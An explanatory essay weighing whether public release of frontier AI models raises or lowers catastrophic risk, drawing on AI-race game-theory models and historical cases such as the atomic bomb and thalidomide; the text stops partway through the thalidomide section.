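# Does releasing frontier AI models to the public raise or lower catastrophic risk?

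## What external deployment is and how it could raise or lower risk

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable in existence at the time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each time one of them finishes a model, it has to decide whether to make it available to everyone, give it to chosen partners, or keep it for its own staff. People who study AI disagree about which choice lowers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, of humans losing control over AI, or of a few people seizing extreme power. Some think public release lowers this risk because people who see what AI can do demand scrutiny and rules, and because sales pay for safety work. Others think it raises the risk by speeding up competition, spreading dangerous abilities and arming attackers.

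### Who gets to use a model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development by whether the system is already doing useful work, such as writing the company's code or helping with its research.

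External deployment lets people outside the company use a model. In a limited external deployment, only selected partners get access. In a public deployment, anyone can use the model through an app, through a paid interface that programmers connect to their own software, or by downloading and running its trained parameters, called open weights. A company can monitor or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. Some companies release a model in stages, by size or by group of users, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as one way a developer can reduce risk.

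The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026. Four months later, when the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared, the company had still not released the model to the public. Selected partners had access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but that did not narrow the gap for everyone else.

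Companies can have good reasons to use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release and reported spending that time on safety research and risk assessment. But staff may have a less restricted version than customers ever get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change code or start training runs.

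The gap may well widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. Interviewees thought a company would gain an advantage by keeping the faster research to itself. They also saw pressures the other way, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, though the participants are close to the work.

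### How release could lower risk

The argument that release lowers risk starts with ordinary use. People who give a model a broken program or a contract can see what it can do without trusting anyone's description. With an unreleased model, the public has only the developer's claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that much more capable models were coming soon and said to "take our word for it" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Listeners who suspected a sales pitch had little means of checking.

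Using the models then has to change people's beliefs in a way that helps, which may not happen. A person whose chatbot invents a court case may decide that AI is overrated, and a person who finds it useful may just want more of it. Using a harmless product also teaches people little about the dangers of a stronger successor.

If enough people become concerned, they can press officials and companies. Release gives them information they can use, and Kwon and Casper list several sources of it: user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal deployment produces none of these, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

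Finally, the pressure has to produce rules or safer practice. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make meaningful improvements once a problem is visible. But legislators can target the wrong systems. The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, for example, limited enforcement to systems that a company had released externally. Public alarm about products may lead to rules that cover only products, leaving the most capable systems, which run inside the companies, without comparable oversight.

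Two further arguments usually accompany this one. The first is that paying customers bring in revenue, some of which can go to safety research or to protecting society. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman promised to make "significant use" of the OpenAI Foundation's resources for work on resilience, such as defences against new pathogens. But revenue also pays for chips and researchers for the next model, so a larger safety budget is by itself little evidence that risk has fallen. The test OpenAI set itself in 2023 was whether the ratio of safety progress to capability progress was rising.

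The other argument is that millions of users find faults that testers miss. Altman was still making this argument in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of New York Times reporting, he maintained that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi had called the argument empty in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023). He argued that releasing a faulty product repeatedly does not fix the fault, and that a drug company has to show its product is safe in trials on consenting volunteers before selling it. The drug comparison works against releasing untested models but is weaker against release after testing, since, as Mizrahi notes, drug makers go on studying a medicine in a larger population after approval. Exposing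 the public to a fault in order to find it is also justified only if the developer can repair it before the damage becomes serious, which is plausible for a chatbot's bad advice and much less so for help with a pathogen.

### How release could raise risk

On the opposing account, a popular release raises risk by showing investors that there is money in AI and competitors that they are behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this case in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He described ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, as a "starting gun" for spending and interest across the industry, and added that it brought OpenAI a great deal of capital. He also worried that if companies get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, each company's habit will affect the others' decisions.

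More money and more rivals bring dangerous models sooner, which leaves less time for safety work. Scott Alexander's 2023 blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* illustrates the worry with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters there had recently expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, around 2043, but by the time of the post they expected it in 2031. By that forecast, researchers had lost twelve of the twenty years they had to learn how to control such a system. Even a chatbot that harms nobody can therefore add to the risk by helping to "burn timeline", or use up that time. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and their shift reflected research advances as well as releases, so the figures are better evidence of how much is at stake than of the effect of any one release.

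Release also helps competitors catch up with the leading developer. They can use the model in their own research or train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. A developer with a shorter lead has less room to stop for safety work without being overtaken. *Beware delaying public deployment* favours release on balance, but describes speeding up other people's AI research as plausibly the biggest downside.

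The same abilities that help a network's owner find security flaws or a student learn virology can also help an intruder or a terrorist. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that biology probably favours attackers more than computer security does, but that developers can more easily make a model refuse dangerous requests in biology without hampering defenders.

Releasing a model might deter rivals instead of drawing them in. Altman made this argument in an email to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, which came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* and is reproduced in Willison (2026). He proposed releasing a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make new efforts harder to fund. A free product can make it harder for a newcomer to sell its own. But Altman also wanted to release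 the model soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (meaning the company Stability AI), so he was also hurrying because of what a rival might do.

### OpenAI's argument and Alexander's objection

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, is the best-known statement of the favourable view. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The company's strategy, called iterative deployment, was to release a series of gradually stronger models so that developers and society could learn from each.

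OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience. It argued that developers should therefore operate weaker systems in the real world first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". It said a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". It also expected wide access to lead to better research and spread power. OpenAI acknowledged that releases could empower malicious actors, disrupt society and accelerate "an unsafe race", and promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. It did not specify what evidence would show this.

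Alexander replied that this was an argument for going slower. Anyone who wanted society to adapt gradually would release one model, wait until society had adjusted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not build everything in secret and release it all at once.

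OpenAI had anticipated part of this. A note to *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that many at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was to avoid a "compute overhang", in which computer chips accumulate while AI research stands still, so that a later breakthrough can use them all at once and abilities jump. If research starts early, progress has to wait for new chips. OpenAI also expected companies to coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety research, found the idea not completely crazy but objected that ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination worse.

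Alexander tried to supply the strongest versions of the case himself. He guessed that OpenAI might want to keep its lead now and use it later, when there would be dangerous systems to study. It might want to make the easy improvements early, so that further progress would depend on buying chips, which is slow and conspicuous. Or it might hope for an early, limited disaster that would frighten governments into acting while they still had years to prepare. He doubted all three. Competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so OpenAI had little lead to save. The safety researchers he had talked to already had enough work with existing models. And every version relied on companies and governments behaving well later, under greater temptation.

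His objection is strong against OpenAI's pace but much weaker against release itself, because a company could build models slowly and still release each one promptly. It could also slow its releases while its internal work continued at full speed, which would nominally satisfy Alexander's schedule but leave the public further behind.

OpenAI came closest to an answer in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it now expected AI to improve continuously, with no single leap to AGI, and that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It said it might one day restrict a risky model to trusted users. That responds to fears of a sudden jump, but does not address how long to wait between models. Mowshowitz pointed out that the investment set off by ChatGPT would matter whether or not progress was continuous, and that iterative deployment works only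 if a company uses it partly to find out when to stop. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the document inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

By 2026 OpenAI had moved somewhat closer to Alexander's view on pace. In April Altman wrote that society has to contend with each level of capability and that this "requires time". He expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious problems before going further. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted AI companies to share those limits so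 that cautious ones would not fall behind, and that they mentioned OpenAI's pause in training that September had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

### Five questions for each release

Both accounts are plausible, and both could be true of the same model. To find out which effects were larger in a given case, it helps to ask the same things of every release and of every decision to withhold:

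1. Who learned what? Officials may learn something different from the public, and rivals something different again.
2. Which rules followed, and did they cover the dangerous activity or only the visible product?
3. What did safety work gain in money, knowledge or access to models, compared with what capability research gained?
4. How did rivals react? They may have sped up, copied the model, held back or changed nothing.
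5. What would have happened without the release?

The last question is the hardest, and its answer differs between groups. For open-weight models, Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, such as theft, distillation or a competitor's release. Suppose a group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so if the model is worth q to the group, release adds an expected value of q × e^(−λt) at that date.

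In the baseline, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, release would then add about 39% of the model's full value for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, many of whom would otherwise still be waiting. Casual attackers, who have almost no other source, would gain nearly all of that value. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and the ranking of policies depends heavily on them. Commey compared controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with minimal restrictions, and found that each was best under some settings.

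## How race models treat visible and hidden progress

How rivals react to a release is hard to observe, because companies rarely explain what they would otherwise have done. Researchers have therefore studied the question with mathematical models in which developers compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology and can move faster by taking less care. Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

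### The Armstrong model

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c + (1 − s), its capability plus what it gains by skipping precautions. (The paper's formula is c − s, which lowers every score by one and leaves the ranking the same.) The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of precautions.

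A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

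The paper compares three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. The paper describes the first as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

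Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by being less careful, with its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win and expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake. This matches the paper's formula. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can choose full safety and still win. Otherwise, in equilibrium, the follower chooses (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes its score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

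Suppose enmity is e = 0.5. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of s = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it loses, it expects half of 0.6, which is 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Greater enmity also raises the risk. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster. Nobody knows how many months of real work a lead of 0.3 represents, so these figures show the direction of each effect but are not forecasts.

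### When seeing a rival's progress helps

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous, but their formulas give more mixed results. The table gives the average probability of disaster for two teams with enmity 0.5, when each team's capability is drawn at random from a narrow or a wide range.

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
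|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Hidden capabilities are more dangerous than public ones in the narrow range, but slightly less dangerous in the wide one. When capabilities are hidden, a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, but it wins only if its rival is also weak, which seldom happens in a wide range. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often.

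The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with a probability. A team whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, both teams are equally likely to win. A team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time at m = 6 and about 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong's.

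When m is very low, teams take full precautions whatever they know about each other, because cutting corners hardly improves their chances. As m rises, the race becomes dangerous, and hidden capabilities are at first more dangerous than public ones. A team that cannot see its rival's progress may cut corners for fear of being behind, whereas two teams that can see a wide gap between them compete less. Public capabilities become more dangerous only when m is high, because teams that know they are close will then give up a lot of safety for a small advantage. In the main worked example, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens at m = 6.

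Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build missiles, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Proof of the true number might have prevented the rush. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, a close rival, hurried its own satellite into orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. Each government also had other reasons for what it did.

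Which of these situations applies to AI depends on m, which nobody has measured. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively favoured openness while a technology is at an early, uncertain stage. They also noted that leading AI companies published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to what one would expect from the Armstrong model. But in their paper they suggest that m is probably high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Most new frontier models are improved versions of earlier ones, so the case for openness is probably weaker now than when the three researchers made it.

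### What a release changes

A release shows rivals what the developer can do, and it may also shrink the developer's lead, for example through distillation. The comparison of hidden and public capabilities applies to the first effect, and the formula s = Δ/e applies to the second. In a moderately decisive race, a release could lower risk by ending a rival's exaggerated fears but raise it by narrowing the gap between them.

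Companies can separate these effects to some extent. A company that publishes a system card for a model it keeps to itself reveals the model's capability but gives away little of its lead. A thief who secretly copies a model's weights shrinks the lead without informing anyone else. Hints about unreleased models, such as Altman's "take our word for it", are closer to Khrushchev's boast, since rivals have to guess how much is true. A release lets rivals measure the released model, but not a stronger one the company may be using internally.

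A release that attracts new competitors raises the risk further. The Armstrong formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five when enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and teams know each other's capabilities. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat a larger field.

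Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, as they would if a lagging developer ran dangerous tests of its own. They set overall safety at a weighted average of the two teams' choices and found that risk rises as the loser's choice gets more weight. Each team then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. Weaker teams have a reason to be more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose, but this effect is smaller. Release can therefore add to the risk if it gives many developers the means to cause an accident, even if none of them overtakes the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed focusing on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

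Whether a narrower lead raises the risk may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, an only moderately hostile follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, so helping it catch up creates the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Helping a bitter enemy catch up could then make the race safer, the opposite of the Armstrong result.

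Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that unsafe choices depended on a player's position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. Unsafe development appealed to players who were behind because it gave them a way to catch up, even though they bore substantial risk themselves. These findings come from exploratory analyses, so they are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction.

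### Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

In the Armstrong model and its extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team chooses its precautions once. Real companies can watch and respond to each other, which makes it possible to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that continually choose how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, below the companies' top speed of 1, and the risk of disaster begins once the leading company gets ahead of that research. Both companies can avoid the risk by developing at speed g, and each has a reason to do so if the other would start racing as soon as it noticed its rival going faster than g.

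Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a model becomes visible only when the company deploys it, after a lag of L. A company that breaks the truce can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of work at top speed. When the danger is low, the companies race however short the lag is. When the danger is moderate, the truce holds only if the lag is short enough. When the danger is high enough, the companies can hold back however long the lag is.

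This is an argument for keeping the internal-public gap small, but a company can do that without releasing a model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access much like an employee's, could track internal progress. Rivals would then learn how far the company had got but could not use its model.

Faster information can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop for good, with news of a stop reaching the rival after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, the companies can end up in an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news helps if each company is sure that the other is rational. But if each suspects that the other will never stop, fast news means that a company loses little by continuing until the rival's stop is confirmed, so neither may stop. In one example,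 each company gives the other only about an 8% chance of being rational. They can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and one can stop first if it takes less than about 0.56. Between those delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

In both papers, a company needs to know whether its rival is still pressing ahead. A public release is a poor source of that information because it shows only what the rival had finished some time ago.

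Companies also choose what to disclose. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds proof of a dangerous ability and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival may take the warning as a sign that the developer has made progress, and speed up. In the model, developers with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Rewarding developers for warnings produces more of them but can also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one.

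Ding nevertheless finds that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident if the developer's only reward for giving them is better protection against an accident that would hurt it too. This is because such a developer would keep quiet if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the better defences did good. Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, from which competitors learned what the model could do although the public could not use it. Ding adds that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

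### What the models leave out

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues contain no voters, regulators or customers, so they cannot be used to test the argument that release makes people demand rules. Adding a safety law shows how much this could matter. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a release cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, raising the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. If the release also leads to an enforced law requiring every team to keep its safety at 0.7 or higher, the chance is at most 30%, lower than before the release. If the law covers only released products and the race continues inside the companies, the chance stays at 80%. Judging which outcome is more realistic requires evidence of what governments did after actual releases.

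These two models also leave out learning from use. The chance of disaster depends only on a team's precautions, so a developer cannot release a weaker AI model early, discover a fault and repair it. Developers also cannot use sales revenue to fund safety research. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) fills part of this gap with a model of when companies deploy. The advantage of being first can make companies deploy too early, but a company may also wait too long to learn from its rivals' experience.

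*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes market size and several kinds of policy in its model. Above a critical market size, companies race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. A very popular product could set off such a race by convincing companies that the market is larger than they had thought. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments improve the outcome in some circumstances.

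*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also treats hidden systems unrealistically. In the paper, an AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it, but a real company can use an unreleased model for its own AI research and lose control of it while doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against "updating too strongly on any specific model", including their own.

The Armstrong model also leaves out the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. In that model, a team with an overwhelming lead is the safest possible winner because it can take every precaution and still win. Any harm its owners then do with the AI enters the model only as a loss to the teams they beat.

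## Three earlier technologies: the atomic bomb, thalidomide and recombinant DNA

The race models contain no voters or lawmakers, so evidence on whether public alarm leads to regulation has to come from history. The public learned of the atomic bomb when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Doctors discovered that the sedative thalidomide harmed unborn children after companies had sold it for four years. Scientists researching recombinant DNA warned the public of a possible danger themselves, before anyone had a product to sell.

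### The attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could be split. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

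News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A bomb would be possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

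By mid-March the Columbia physicists and a French team under Frédéric Joliot had each found that fission releases neutrons. The French published their results, but the Americans held their papers back, and Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose a plan. Physicists would still submit papers on fission to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. The cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. (People who find software flaws now do something similar when they tell the maker before the public.) Prominent British physicists agreed to the plan, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. His team also feared losing credit and, with it, funding for nuclear power research. An American news release had also led them to believe, wrongly, that the secret was already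 out.

On April 22 the French group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both began official research. Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. This is strong evidence that publication can start a race, because officials acted on this particular result. Only the Columbia group had been doing a similar experiment, so a pact not to publish might have gained some time, but fission itself was already public and other laboratories would probably have reached the same result.

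Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave it up and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. That June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks, and without any government involvement, the committee controlled what American journals published about fission.

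The effect of the secrecy is harder to judge. The German project employed perhaps 1,000 people, and historians still disagree about how hard its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, tried to build a bomb. The secrecy also aroused suspicion. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* recounts how a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce. He concluded that there was a secret programme and wrote to warn Stalin in April 1942. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, the letter probably would not have been enough by itself, since Soviet spies were also sending reports about British and German work.

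### What Hiroshima did and what spies did

Stalin had good information about the bomb for years before he gave it priority. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, and nothing happened for about a year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, attributes the delay to the German army's advance on Moscow and to Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, who suspected a trap. The State Committee of Defence restarted research with *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which required the Academy of Sciences to set up a nuclear laboratory, build equipment for separating uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs) and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The work went slowly because Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who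 became the project's scientific leader, had trouble recruiting people during the war. In May 1945 he and Beria requested another 400 people for his laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had at most about 1,000 people.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Two weeks later the Soviet State Defense Committee's *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945) put Beria in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed some 26 million Soviet people. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including miners and construction workers.

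Spying saved the Soviet scientists time once they were trying in earnest. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to them in detail and told them about a property of plutonium that they couldn't discover themselves because they had no samples. They decided to copy the bomb, and the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) listed an equivalent of it as the first of two designs. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Open publication also helped. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, building on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain the year before, calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish the paper.

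Stalin might have started the crash programme without Hiroshima. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told him that the United States had an unusually destructive weapon. Three Soviet participants later remembered Stalin saying that the Soviet project would have to speed up. Soviet agents had also reported that a test was coming. Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case. Hiroshima probably sped up the decision and made the programme larger, because it proved that the weapon worked and that the United States was willing to use it.

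Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, had foreseen part of this. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The scientists thought other countries would be more willing to accept international control if the United States could say it had the weapon and had not used it. If control was impossible, they wanted the government to delay revealing the bomb, so that rivals would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork".

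The second argument counts against a demonstration as well as an attack. Franck and colleagues expected that, without an agreement, the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the first Soviet test came four years later. A government history, *The Manhattan Project*, records that a panel of scientific advisers rejected the proposed demonstration because they thought no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender.

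### The rules that followed the bomb

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945) of how it had built the bomb. Smyth wrote that citizens were responsible for national policy and could decide wisely "only if they are informed". He wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to everyone else. Soviet scientists also learned from the report which methods had worked, and the Soviet Union published a careful Russian translation. American officials had cut a sentence from the second edition about an unforeseen effect that nearly stopped the plutonium reactors. The Russian translation included it, so someone had evidently compared the two American editions.

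Publicity did help citizens influence the law. The first bill on atomic energy had the army's support, but scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against military control, and Truman withdrew his backing before the end of November 1945. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put a civilian commission in control of both weapons and peaceful research. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the scientists had also wanted openness, but late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. The American Physical Society's account of the campaign attributes some of the changes to a spying case that February. The law settled who would control the weapons at home but did not limit their number, and by 1960 the United States had more than 20,000.

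Attempts to agree on international control of the atomic bomb failed. An American committee proposed a world authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make bombs. The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added that the Soviet Union should not be able to veto punishment of violators. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the Soviet counter-proposal of June 1946 to ban nuclear weapons first and work out enforcement afterwards. Neither government changed its position. When the United Nations commission voted that December, ten members supported Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

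Better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, saying decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Holloway started his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb in advance and treat it as a shared danger. He came to doubt that this would have worked, though he still thinks more candour at Potsdam might have eased the mistrust that followed.

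The Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, recounts how an American detection system, finished just in time, picked up the test, which Truman announced three weeks later. Supporters of a far more powerful hydrogen bomb, who had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, then argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead in building one. They won the argument in January 1950. Soviet scientists had recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing about it until Truman announced the American decision. He then immediately ordered draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within a month. Soviet secrecy made the Americans fear the worst, and the announcement of the American hydrogen bomb decision spurred the Soviet Union on, much as the race models would predict.

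### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957, and other firms sold it across much of the world. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug damaged embryos in early pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. Many died in infancy, and nobody knows how many miscarriages the drug caused. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the injuries.

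Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug for long periods, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company withdrew the application in March 1962. By then it had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors in a loosely supervised trial, and the FDA identified 17 births in the country affected by the drug.

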